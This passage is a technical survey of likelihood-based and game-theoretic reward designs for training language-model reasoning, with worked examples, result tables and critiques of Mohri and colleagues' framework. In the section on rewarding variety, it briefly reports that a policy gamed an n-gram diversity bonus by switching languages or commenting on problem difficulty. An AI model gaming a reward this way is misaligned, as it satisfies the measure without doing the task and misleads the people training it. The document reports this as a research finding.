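Related methods differ mainly in how they combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens. VeriFree multiplies them. LaTRO, introduced in *Language Models Are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024), adds their logarithms and subtracts a KL penalty on the working, β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. *RLPR* (2025) uses their arithmetic mean. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) describes NOVER as using the geometric mean of the tokens' perplexities. This is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of their probabilities, because a token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability.

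Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, bring these functions into one framework, Native Reasoning Training, and add weighted sums that emphasise difficult tokens. One version weights each token by the negative log of its probability when the model answers without reasoning first.

The choice matters most when an answer mixes easy and difficult tokens. Suppose a reference answer has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 without any reasoning. After useful reasoning, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.50.

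| Function | Used by | No working | Useful working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | VeriFree | 0.010 | 0.256 |
| Sum of logarithms | LaTRO, JEPO with n = 1 | −4.64 | −1.36 |
| Arithmetic mean | RLPR | 0.745 | 0.725 |
| Geometric mean | Native Reasoning Training; NOVER as a reciprocal | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Sum weighted by −log of the probability without working | Native Reasoning Training | 0.08 | 2.33 |

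Only the arithmetic mean gives a higher score without working, because small losses on the three easy tokens outweigh a large gain on the difficult one. Wang and colleagues saw a similar failure in their implementation of RLPR, where the traces became short, repetitive and poor. With their own versions of the method, the model kept writing long traces. These versions also reward a trace only if it does better than the model's answer without working.

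Wang and colleagues trained three base models on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs covering many kinds of task. With Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning on the answers gave an overall score of 46.0. Their versions of VeriFree, JEPO and RLPR scored 48.1, 49.0 and 50.8, and the −log weighting scored 56.2. On GSM8K, the weighting reached 76.0%, compared with 65.0% for RLPR. The ranking changed with the other two models. The geometric mean did best with Mistral-7B, and all three older methods did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Because Wang and colleagues implemented the competing methods themselves, others need to confirm the size of the gaps.

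Chen and colleagues had tested LaTRO on GSM8K two years earlier. Greedy accuracy rose from 47.8% to 67.3% for Mistral-7B, from 72.9% to 87.6% for Phi-3.5 and from 76.8% to 80.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions gave 57.2%, 75.8% and 73.2%, respectively. For each method, they reported the saved model that did best on the test, so all the scores after training are probably somewhat too high.

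### A comparison on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards under the same conditions. They trained two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, on about 7,000 MATH problems and, separately, on about 39,000 problems from DeepScaleR, another mathematics collection. Each question had 32 traces. The results for Qwen on MATH are typical:

| Training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Accuracy when sampling (%) | Perplexity |
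|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.9 |
| 0/1 reward | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.3 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.9 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | 57.4 | 47.3 | 2.0 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning without working | 18.3 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

Sampling here means drawing the answer at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The perplexity column measures how well the model predicts the reference answer, and lower is better. A value of 2 means the answer's tokens have a typical probability of one half.

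Greedy accuracy hardly depends on the reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that all the likelihood-based rewards beat the 0/1 reward, but for Qwen on DeepScaleR the log-probability reward scored slightly lower, at 37.9% compared with 38.3%. Most differences are only a point or two, and each result averages just two runs. The largest gain was for Llama on DeepScaleR, from 28.6% to 32.4%. Answers counted as correct only if they matched the reference text exactly, which may favour methods that train on that text.

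When the answers were sampled, the log-probability reward did 7 to 13 points worse than the 0/1 reward in all four combinations of model and dataset. To see why, suppose a model cannot tell certain workings apart, and the reference answer is 12 after 60% of them and 120 after the rest. If the model answers 12 with probability q and 120 otherwise, its expected log-probability is 0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.6. Its expected probability is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. Greedy decoding picks 12 at either value of q, so it is right 60% of the time. Sampling is right 60% of the time at q = 1 but only 52% of the time at q = 0.6.

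The log-probability reward thus trains the model to spread its answers according to its uncertainty, which explains the low perplexity. This helps users judge how far to trust an answer, and it reduces accuracy only slightly under greedy decoding. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that this spread also explains why Tang and colleagues, who tested at temperature 1, found the simple log-probability reward weaker.

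JEPO should fall between the two, since averaging before the logarithm weakens the incentive to hedge. The researchers ran it only with groups of four traces. In every combination, its sampled accuracy was 3.5 to 6.2 points above the plain log-probability reward's but below the probability reward's. With greedy decoding, they saw no strong difference and judged JEPO's extra complexity unjustified.

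### Long answers and vanishing traces

A reward that needs no checker would be most valuable for proofs and other long answers. The plain probability reward fails on them because the product of many token probabilities is tiny. At the Llama model's initial per-token average on proofs, a 200-token reference answer has a probability of about 10^−112, so every trace in a group gets a reward of practically zero.

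Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained on two sets of about 50,000 long answers each: Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with responses, and NuminaProof, a set of mathematical proofs. No program could grade the results, so they measured perplexity on held-out reference answers.

| Model and data | Before training | Probability | Log-probability | Supervised fine-tuning | Trace length before | Trace length after log-probability training |
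|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 | 9 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 | 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 | 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 | 17 |

The log-probability reward matched supervised fine-tuning almost exactly because the model had stopped reasoning and was learning to predict the answer directly from the question. Its traces shrank to about ten tokens, including the formatting tokens. RLPR's average and JEPO led to nearly the same result, although JEPO's traces were 34 tokens long in one case.

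Traces were under pressure to shorten from the start. Before training, longer traces for the same question tended to give the reference answer a lower log-probability, and the answer was more likely directly after the question than after a trace. Leave-one-out baselines compare traces for the same question, so they reward the shorter ones. On the short mathematics answers, traces also shrank at first under the log-probability reward, but they grew back later in training. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that the model can do the necessary computation internally while writing a long answer, but not while writing one of a few tokens.

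This can also happen with short answers. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained with JEPO and LaTRO on the 61,000 general questions with very short answers lost nearly all their reasoning and ended up worse than before training. On cleaner mathematics data, both methods worked normally. JEPO scored 83.0% on MATH-500 and LaTRO scored 82.6%, compared with 83.8% for a rule-based checker and 84.6% for VeriFree. Noise in the general questions is one possible cause of the failure.

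Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to keep the traces long by strengthening the KL term and by penalising short traces. Both measures preserved length but made the reference answers less probable. They also tried first training a model to predict the answers after its own traces, without training the traces themselves. Traces then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still only matched supervised fine-tuning.

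Tang and colleagues had more success with proofs. JEPO predicted unseen reference proofs better than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data, and it was still ahead at the end of training. This held for both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. For proofs, the answer part of the gradient needed a weight of about 1, and without it progress stopped early. Tang and colleagues suggest that a trace for a proof is usually only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write the proof itself.

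According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, those runs were about ten times as long as theirs, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The models were also larger, so it is unclear which difference prevented the collapse. The collapse therefore seems avoidable, but preventing it may take far more computation than training on short answers. For the same number of passes through the data, JEPO also uses more computation than supervised fine-tuning, since it samples four traces for every question and supervised fine-tuning samples none. Both groups measured only how well the trained models predict proofs that people had already written, not whether the models write more correct proofs.

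## Answer-level fine-tuning as a game with a target distribution

Most of the objectives so far reward a known correct answer. At ICML 2026, Mohri and colleagues presented a framework that covers any convex function of the answer distribution, including goals such as variety that need no reference answer. It recasts training as a game between the policy and an auxiliary target distribution q over answers. The recasting is sound, but it helps less with the intractable sum over traces than the paper suggests, and the tested algorithms depart from the theory in several places.

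### Replacing a curve with its tangents

The objective is the one defined at the start, to minimise the average over questions of

R(ν(·|x)) + β KL(π‖π₀), with β above zero.

R must be convex, which means that its graph never falls below any of its tangents. For example, if R = −log p, the tangent at p = 0.20 is the line 2.61 − 5p, and −log p never falls below it. Minimising this line instead of the curve is the familiar problem of maximising expected reward, with a reward of 5 for each correct answer. But the line matches the curve only near p = 0.20, so the game adds a player who chooses the tangent.

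With several possible answers, a tangent has one slope u(z) for each answer z. The Fenchel conjugate of R gives the height at which to place it:

R*(u) = max over ν of [Σ u(z) ν(z) − R(ν)].

This is the most by which the sloping surface Σ u(z) ν(z) exceeds R. Subtracting it moves the surface to where it just touches R from below. In the example, the slope is −5 and R* is −2.61, so the line becomes 2.61 − 5p. At every point, a convex function equals the highest of its tangents (given a mild continuity condition), so

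R(ν) = max over u of [Σ u(z) ν(z) − R*(u)].

Substituting this into the objective gives a problem that minimises over the policy and maximises over the slopes. The policy now affects the task term only through Σ u(z) ν(z), which is the average of u(E(y)) over traces drawn from the policy. Sampling traces gives an estimate of that average.

Reinforcement learning researchers had already used this construction. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, turned convex goals for sequential decisions into a game between a policy player and a cost player. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) points out that once the slopes are fixed, optimizing the policy is a standard reinforcement learning problem whose rewards are the negatives of the slopes. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022)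 describes policy-gradient methods built on the same idea. Mohri and colleagues apply the construction to final answers, keep the KL term on whole traces, and write the slopes as a probability distribution.

For that last step, they set u(z) = −β log q(z). Adding the same constant to every slope changes nothing, because the answer probabilities always add up to one, so one can choose the constant that makes q add up to one as well. The game is then

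G(π, q) = β KL(π‖π₀) − β × [average of log q(E(y)) over traces from π] − R*(−β log q).

The policy π is chosen to minimise G, and the target distribution q is chosen to maximise it. The main theorem states that minimising the maximum of G over q gives exactly the same policy as the original objective.

### The best policy for a fixed target

Suppose q is fixed. The last term of G is then a constant, and the other two combine into

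β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) q(E(y)))], summed over all traces y.

Apart from a constant, this is β times the KL divergence of π from the distribution proportional to π₀(y|x) q(E(y)). It is smallest when the two are equal, so the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) q(E(y)).

For "What is 15% of 80?", suppose the target gives probability 0.6 to 12, 0.3 to 120 and 0.1 to 8.

| Trace | Answer | Starting model | Times q | Best policy |
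|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| B | 12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| C | 12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| D | 120 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| E | 8 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Traces with the same answer keep their relative probabilities, so the probability of the flawed trace C doubles along with those of A and B. The policy answers 12 with probability 0.40, not the target's q(12) = 0.6, because q multiplies the starting model's probabilities rather than replacing them. This matters for the coherence case below.

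### Choosing the target

For a fixed policy, the best tangent touches R at the current answer distribution, so its slope for each answer z is the derivative of R with respect to ν(z|x). The reward for z is minus that derivative.

| Goal | R | Reward for answer z | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −p | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Log-probability of the reference answer z* | −log ν(z*) | 1/ν(z*) if z = z*, otherwise 0 | Yes |
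| Variety (entropy) | Σ ν log ν | −log ν(z) − 1 | Yes |
| Variety (collisions) | ½ Σ ν² | −ν(z) | Yes |
| Agreement (low entropy) | −Σ ν log ν | log ν(z) + 1 | No |

Differentiating the original objective directly gives the same weights as these rewards, with the sign reversed because the policy minimises R. A small policy step against the best target is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step. Every reward except the correctness reward still depends on ν(z|x), which nobody can compute exactly. In a June 2026 talk on the framework, Mohri and colleagues say that the intractable sum over traces "disappeared", but this is true only of the policy's half of the game, since the target's half still requires the sum.

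In practice, their general algorithm, Game-GRPO, estimates the answer distribution from a group of samples:

1. Sample K traces for a question and extract their answers.
2. Compute a target q from the answer counts (the target step).
3. Give each trace the reward log q(E(y)), standardise the rewards within the group, and make a GRPO update (the policy step).

Standardising the rewards changes the problem slightly. The theory assumes a fixed balance between the reward and the KL term, but dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales the rewards by a different amount for each question.

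### When the answer is known

For correctness, R is a straight line, so there is only one tangent to choose. The target is q(z) ∝ exp(r(z)/β), where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This target stays fixed during training, so the game reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and adds nothing to the methods of earlier sections. The best policy multiplies the probability of every correct trace by exp(1/β) before normalising. In the running example, the success rate rises from 0.20 to 0.40 with β = 1, to 0.65 with β = 0.5 and to almost 1 with β = 0.1.

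The target has to move with the policy when R = −log ν(z*), which Mohri and colleagues use to represent supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer. The derivative in the table gives a reward of 1/ν(z*), the 1/p weight of maximum likelihood training, and this reward falls as the policy improves. But Mohri and colleagues describe this target as fixed too, with all of q's probability on z*.

The two targets lead to different policies. If q puts all its probability on 12, the best policy gives every wrong trace zero probability, whatever the value of β. Minimising −log p + β KL(π‖π₀) directly with β = 1 gives a success rate of only 0.58, because the KL term penalises moving further from π₀. The reward there is 1/0.58 = 1.72, and multiplying the correct traces' probabilities under π₀ by exp(1.72) and renormalising gives 0.58 again, as an equilibrium requires.

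The June talk extends the fixed-target description to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, giving DeepSeek-R1 as an example. A reward of r = 1 for a correct answer gives a target that weights answers by exp(r/β). This target is less concentrated than one that puts all probability on a single answer, and approaches it only as β approaches zero.

### Rewarding variety

To make answers more varied, one can maximise their entropy. The reward is then −log ν(z), up to a constant. Diversity-GRPO estimates it as −log(count/K), where K is the number of traces in the group and count is the number that give the same answer. In a group of 16, an answer that appears once gets a reward of 2.77, and one that appears eight times gets 0.69. A second version minimises the chance that two traces give the same answer and uses the reward 1 − count/K, which stays between 0 and 1.

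Neither reward depends on whether the answer is right. If a model gives the correct answer 90% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 10%, the entropy reward is 0.11 for the correct answer and 2.30 for the wrong one. Training on this reward alone would lower accuracy on a mathematics question. Mohri and colleagues have open-ended generation in mind, and they report no experiments with Diversity-GRPO.

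They present the logarithmic version as a derivation of an "inverse-frequency" reward, which they attribute to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The reward in that paper instead multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, which is the share of the other responses in the group that differ in meaning. In a group of four where only two responses match, the matching responses each have a diversity score of 2/3 and the other two each have a score of 1. The diversity score is linear in the number of matching responses, like the second version of Diversity-GRPO. For mathematics, a wrong answer gets no reward, however unusual it is.

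Li and colleagues also compare whole solutions, using a classifier that judges whether two solutions are equivalent. Two correct traces with the same answer can then earn different rewards, which cannot happen when the objective depends only on the answer distribution. They trained Qwen3 base models on 10,000 problems and tested them on four sets of competition problems. With the 4-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 was 26.9%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and pass@128 was 61.0%, compared with 53.4%. With the 14-billion-parameter model, pass@1 was 1.9 points higher than GRPO's and pass@128 was 10.2 points higher.

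When variety was measured by counting unusual four-word sequences instead, pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below GRPO's. The policy often earned the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. The results support rewarding varied correct solutions when variety is measured well, but they do not test the entropy game.

R can also limit the answer distribution if it is zero inside a permitted region and infinite outside it. The resulting method, Safety-GRPO, subtracts a penalty for undesirable answers and increases the penalty while the policy exceeds the limit. Mohri and colleagues report that in one test, the method reduced average toxicity on harmful prompts from 0.073 to 0.068, while the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 100% to 99%.

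### Agreement across paraphrases

If a question has only one right answer, a model that answers two wordings of it differently must be wrong at least once. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) use this inconsistency as a training signal in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*. They call a model coherent if it has the same output distribution for any two equivalent inputs, and move the starting model to the nearest coherent one.

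Their theorem guarantees that this does not increase the model's distance from an ideal policy π*, provided that π* is itself coherent and belongs to the family of policies under consideration. Writing π̂ for the new policy and averaging over inputs,

KL(π*‖π̂) ≤ KL(π*‖π₀) − KL(π̂‖π₀).

The model improves by at least the distance it moves. A model that makes the same mistake in both wordings is already coherent, so it does not move or improve.

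Suppose the model gives different answer probabilities for "What is 15% of 80?" and for a paraphrase, and both wordings are equally common. The nearest coherent answer distribution is the geometric mean of the two distributions. To compute it, we multiply the two probabilities of each answer, take the square root, and rescale the results to sum to one.

| Answer | Original | Paraphrase | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
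|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 120 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

If the ideal policy always answers 12, the average KL divergence from it falls from 1.06 to 0.96, as the theorem requires, but the average success rate also falls, from 0.40 to 0.38. The guarantee concerns log-probability, which increases a lot when the probability of 12 for the original wording rises from 0.20. Greedy decoding improves, since 12 is now the most probable answer to both wordings.

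Mohri and colleagues adapt this idea to final answers, so that the reasoning can still differ between wordings. To fit it into the game, they let R depend on the answer distributions of both wordings. R is a convex function that is zero if the two distributions are equal and infinite otherwise. They give the geometric mean as the target q.

This does not work with the derived policy formula, which multiplies the starting probabilities by q. A q shared by both wordings cannot make them agree unless it puts all its probability on one answer. The odds of 12 against 120 are 0.4 in the original and 3 in the paraphrase, a ratio of 7.5. A shared q multiplies both odds by the same amount, so the ratio stays at 7.5. With the geometric mean as q, the success rates become 0.23 and 0.65, no closer than before. To bring the wordings together, each needs its own multiplier, or the model has to imitate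 the consensus directly, as in one version of the 2025 method.

The practical algorithm does use such a target, though for different reasons. The geometric mean is hard to compute from samples, so the paper replaces it with the arithmetic mean, which is the share of pooled traces with each answer. A theorem bounds the loss from this substitution by 2LB × H², where H² measures how much the wordings disagree and L and B are constants that limit how steep certain functions can be. In the example, H² is 0.092 and the whole gain is 0.097, so the bound guarantees some improvement only if LB is below about a half. The paper gives no bound for the final step, which replaces the arithmetic mean with its most common answer. If that answer is wrong, the target gives the correct one zero probability.

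Coherence-GRPO is majority-vote training with the votes pooled across wordings. A program samples K traces for the question and K for its paraphrase, then gives a reward of 1 to every trace with the most common answer in the pool and 0 to the rest. Pooling can correct the vote on a question like the one above, where votes from the original wording alone would favor 120. With 32 traces per wording, the pooled vote picks 12 about two-thirds of the time. If the model also preferred 120 in the paraphrase, pooling would reinforce the error.

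Pairwise-GRPO is meant for answers with no standard form. It needs only a function that measures how much two outputs disagree, and it rewards each trace for its average agreement with the pool. With exact matching, the average rewards in the example would be close to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so the reward for 12 would be only slightly higher than the reward for 120.

Both algorithms favour concentrated answers, and the paper gives minimising entropy as an example of a coherence goal. But entropy is concave, so R no longer equals its highest tangent. The highest convex function that stays below entropy is zero everywhere, because entropy is zero whenever the model always gives one answer. Using entropy in the game would therefore remove the task term and leave the starting model unchanged. Minimising entropy directly with β below 1 has the opposite problem, because always giving any one of the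 starting model's possible answers is a separate local minimum. The lowest minimum is at the starting model's most probable answer, here 120.

### Whether taking turns reaches the equilibrium

The paper's main procedure alternates exact best responses, finding the best target for the current policy and then the best policy for that target. Mohri and colleagues state that this converges in every strictly convex-concave game, but that is false. The theorem they cite is about minimisation, where both steps lower the same function, whereas in a game one player raises the function that the other lowers.

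In a game with payoff x²/2 + axy − y²/2, one player chooses x to minimise the payoff and the other chooses y to maximise it. The payoff is strictly convex in x and strictly concave in y, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. If the players take turns choosing their best replies, the second player chooses y = ax and the first then chooses x = −ay, so each round multiplies x by −a². With a = 2, x goes from 1 to −4, then 16, then −64. The players move away from the equilibrium whenever a is above 1.

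The same thing can happen in answer-level training. In the entropy version of the variety goal with β = 1, the best target is q(z) ∝ 1/ν(z). If the starting model gives three answers probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, multiplying it by this target makes them equally likely. The best target is then uniform, and multiplying the starting model by a uniform target gives back 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The policy alternates between these two distributions forever and never reaches the optimum, which is about 0.26, 0.42 and 0.32.

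For the log-probability goal, the risk of cycling is greatest on hard questions. If the starting model gives the reference answer 1% of the time and β = 1, the optimal success rate is about 28%, but exact best responses end up alternating between almost 100% and 2.7%.

The paper also claims that an approximate equilibrium gives a nearly optimal policy. This is true if the equilibrium's target is close to the best response. Otherwise the claim can fail, because the paper defines an approximate equilibrium using the game's value at only one target, and a poorly chosen target can make a bad policy look good.

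These errors do not affect the equivalence between the game and the original objective, and they do not mean that real training will cycle. A GRPO update changes the policy only slightly, and small enough steps against the current best target amount to gradient descent on the original objective. The paper also describes a slower method that makes small updates to both players and averages their choices over time. This method converges under standard conditions, but it must return to each question many times. In the June talk, Mohri and colleagues list convergence rates for alternating best responses in practical training as an open problem.

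### What the experiments tested

In the synthetic test described earlier, Game-GRPO beat REINFORCE because of its group baseline. The correct answer there is known, so the target is fixed and the result does not test the game.

The language-model experiments used training questions from GSM8K without their reference answers. Qwen2.5-3B wrote one paraphrase of each question. Training ran for 3,200 steps, with two questions per step and 32 traces for each wording (one question and 24 traces for Phi-3). It updated only a small set of parameters added to each model. The table gives percent accuracy with greedy decoding on the 1,319 test questions.

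| Model | Before training | Coherence-GRPO | Pairwise-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 75.1 | 80.4 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 66.2 | 69.4 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 73.7 | 81.5 | 82.9 |

The gains range from 3.2 to 9.2 points. Each figure has a 95% interval of about 2.5 points either way, which accounts for the number of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The smallest gain, for Llama with Coherence-GRPO, is therefore uncertain. The others are larger than the choice of questions alone would likely explain.

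The only comparison is with the untrained model, so it is unclear what produced the gains. Majority-vote training on the original questions alone would show whether paraphrases help, since that method already improves mathematics scores without them. GRPO with reference answers would show how much performance is lost by training without those answers. A majority vote among samples from the untrained model would show whether training does more than make the model give its existing majority answer more often.

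The same methods gave mixed results on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Exact match counts only answers with the right wording, while F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Coherence-GRPO | Pairwise-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Exact match | 33.0 | 32.9 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | F1 | 39.7 | 39.6 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Exact match | 39.1 | 40.3 | 47.9 |
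| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | F1 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 53.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | Exact match | 32.0 | 32.0 | 45.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | F1 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 50.5 |

Coherence-GRPO barely changed the scores. Mohri and colleagues attribute this to exact matching, which treats "NYC" and "New York City" as different answers and splits the vote between them. Pairwise-GRPO used a separate model to judge how similar answers were in meaning, and did much better on two of the three models. Part of its gain probably came from changes in how answers were worded. Phi-3's exact-match score rose by 13.5 points but its F1 by only 7.8, as one would expect if some answers that were already partly right became shorter or more standard.

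### Bias from small groups

Several of these rewards take the logarithm of an answer's share of the group. In a sequel from May 2026, Mohri and colleagues study the error this causes, which is the Jensen bias described earlier. If an answer has probability q and appears X times among K independent samples, the bias in log(X/K) is approximately

−(1 − q) / (2Kq).

With K = 16 and q = 0.1, the error is −0.28. It grows as q shrinks, and is described in the sequel as an "anti-exploration penalty" on rare answers that makes the policy collapse onto common ones.

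The formula is right for an answer chosen before sampling, if we exclude samples in which it never appears. In training, however, each trace is rewarded for its own answer, and the count includes that trace. The count is 1 plus the number of matches among the other K − 1 traces, so it is never zero, and the answer's average share of the K traces is q + (1 − q)/K instead of q. This raises the logarithm by about (1 − q)/(Kq), twice the size of the Jensen error. The net bias is about +(1 − q)/(2Kq), the same size as in the sequel's formula but with the opposite sign.

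The next table compares the formula with exact averages for K = 16.

| True q | log q | Average of log(count/16) | Actual bias | Sequel's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.66 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.97 | +0.33 | −0.28 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.67 | +1.93 | −3.09 |

Rare answers therefore get too much reward when the reward is log(count/K), which favours agreement, and too little when it is −log(count/K), which favours variety. Under the variety reward, an answer that appears once in 16 traces gets 2.77 whether its true probability is one in thirty or one in a million. The bias weakens both kinds of reward, but it discourages exploration only under the variety reward. It does not affect the versions of Coherence-GRPO and Pairwise-GRPO in the experiments above, since neither takes a logarithm of the count.

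The sequel's simplest remedy is to choose an R whose reward is a polynomial in q. For a power q^m, an exactly unbiased estimate from K independent samples is

X(X − 1)…(X − m + 1) / [K(K − 1)…(K − m + 1)].

For q², an answer that appears 3 times in 16 gives (3 × 2)/(16 × 15) = 0.025, whereas squaring 3/16 gives 0.035.

Including the trace's own answer also affects these estimates. For the linear variety reward, 1 − count/K, the expected value becomes (1 − q)(K − 1)/K, which is harmless because it is the right reward multiplied by a constant. For q², the estimate is too high by 2q(1 − q)/K on average. With K = 16 and q = 0.1, the average estimate is 0.021 instead of 0.010. Counting matches only among the other traces, and replacing K with K − 1, removes this bias. Li and colleagues count this way in their diversity score.

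The logarithm has no unbiased estimate of this kind, so the sequel looks for the best approximation. An answer with probability q affects the expected gradient in proportion to q, so the researchers minimise the worst-case error in q log q, which stays finite as q approaches zero. They prove that the smallest achievable worst-case error shrinks in proportion to 1/K², compared with 1/K for simple corrections. Doubling the group size K therefore cuts the error to about a quarter instead of a half.

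A program reaches this limit by solving an optimisation problem once for each group size K and storing a table of K + 1 rewards, one for each possible count from 0 to K. During training, it looks up the reward instead of taking a logarithm. Adding the term (1 − q̂)/(2Kq̂) to log q̂, where q̂ = X/K, works for common answers but fails when q is around 1/K. Adding a small constant to every count also leaves an error proportional to 1/K. Another version of the table has slightly more bias but less noise.

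The published table is based on X counting K independent samples of a fixed answer, so it contains an entry for zero that training never uses. The limit still holds when the count includes the trace's own answer, because the expected gradient weight is still a polynomial in q of degree K and the same theorem about approximating q log q applies. One would only need to solve the optimisation again with the right probabilities.

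The only reported training results for the table are in the June talk by Mohri and colleagues. They compare it with the ordinary logarithm, in percent:

| Model | Test | Logarithm | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 92.1 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen-7B | MathQA | 57.0 ± 1.4 | 62.3 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 85.6 ± 1.2 | 87.2 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-8B | MathQA | 49.1 ± 0.9 | 52.8 ± 0.6 |

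The table did better in all four comparisons, especially on MathQA, a set of math word problems. The talk attributes this to removing the penalty on rare answers. That explanation is doubtful because the bias in training has the opposite sign for an agreement reward. The gain may come from another difference between the two sets of rewards, such as their range. A run with a linear reward, or with a logarithm of the matches among the other traces, would help distinguish these explanations.

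## Loss of variety among correct solutions

Most mathematics questions have one right answer but many correct solutions. Training on 0/1 rewards often leaves a model using fewer of them than before. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, attributes this to the reward being the same for every correct trace.

### One solution or many

For "What is 15% of 80?", a policy that always writes trace A has a success rate of 1, and so does a policy that always writes C or any policy that mixes A, B and C. All of these policies maximise expected correctness, so a model that has memorised one solution scores as well as a model that can produce many.

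The training procedure determines which of these policies results. Policy gradients tend to strengthen the solutions that are already common. With one logit per trace, the gradient of p is at first twice as large for A's logit as for B's or C's. If we follow the exact gradient in very small steps until the success rate reaches 0.90, A's share of the correct traces rises from 50% to 85%. Sampling can make this worse, because a correct trace that doesn't appear in a group gets no credit.

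### The filtered model and the KL term

The filtered model, which an earlier section used to weight traces in expectation-maximisation, keeps only the correct traces, here A, B and C at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. It also has a special place among the policies that are always correct. Write p₀ for the starting model's success rate. For any always-correct policy q,

KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖filtered model) + log(1/p₀).

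The last term is the same for every q, so the filtered model is the always-correct policy closest to the starting model.

Adding a KL term to the objective therefore breaks the tie. As the previous section showed, the policy that maximises p − β KL(π‖π₀) multiplies the probability of every correct trace by exp(1/β) and renormalises. With β = 0.5, the multiplier of 7.39 raises the total weight of the correct traces from 0.20 to 1.48. The wrong traces keep their weight of 0.80, so the success rate is 1.48/2.28, or 0.65.

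| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | Success rate | KL from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Filtered model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

As β falls towards zero, the best policy approaches the filtered model. At exactly zero, the KL term disappears, and all policies that are always correct score equally again.

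The effect of a given β depends on the model's starting success rate on each question. With β = 0.5, the best success rate is 0.88 if the model starts at 0.50, but only 0.07 if it starts at 0.01. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. A target of 0.90 requires β = 0.45 if the model starts at 0.50, and β = 0.23 if it starts at 0.10.

### Why a small β can still cause collapse

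This account assumes that the model can represent any distribution over traces, but a real language model may be unable to represent the filtered model. Memorising one solution is easy, since the model only has to learn which token comes next at each point. To match the filtered model, it has to adjust its probabilities wherever solutions branch, according to how often each continuation ends in a correct answer.

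Dymetman illustrates the consequence with five possible outputs, the first three of which are correct. In the table, a model's distance from the filtered model is half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities.

| Policy | Probabilities of the five outputs | Success rate | Distance from filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
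| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Varied policy | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Concentrated policy | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

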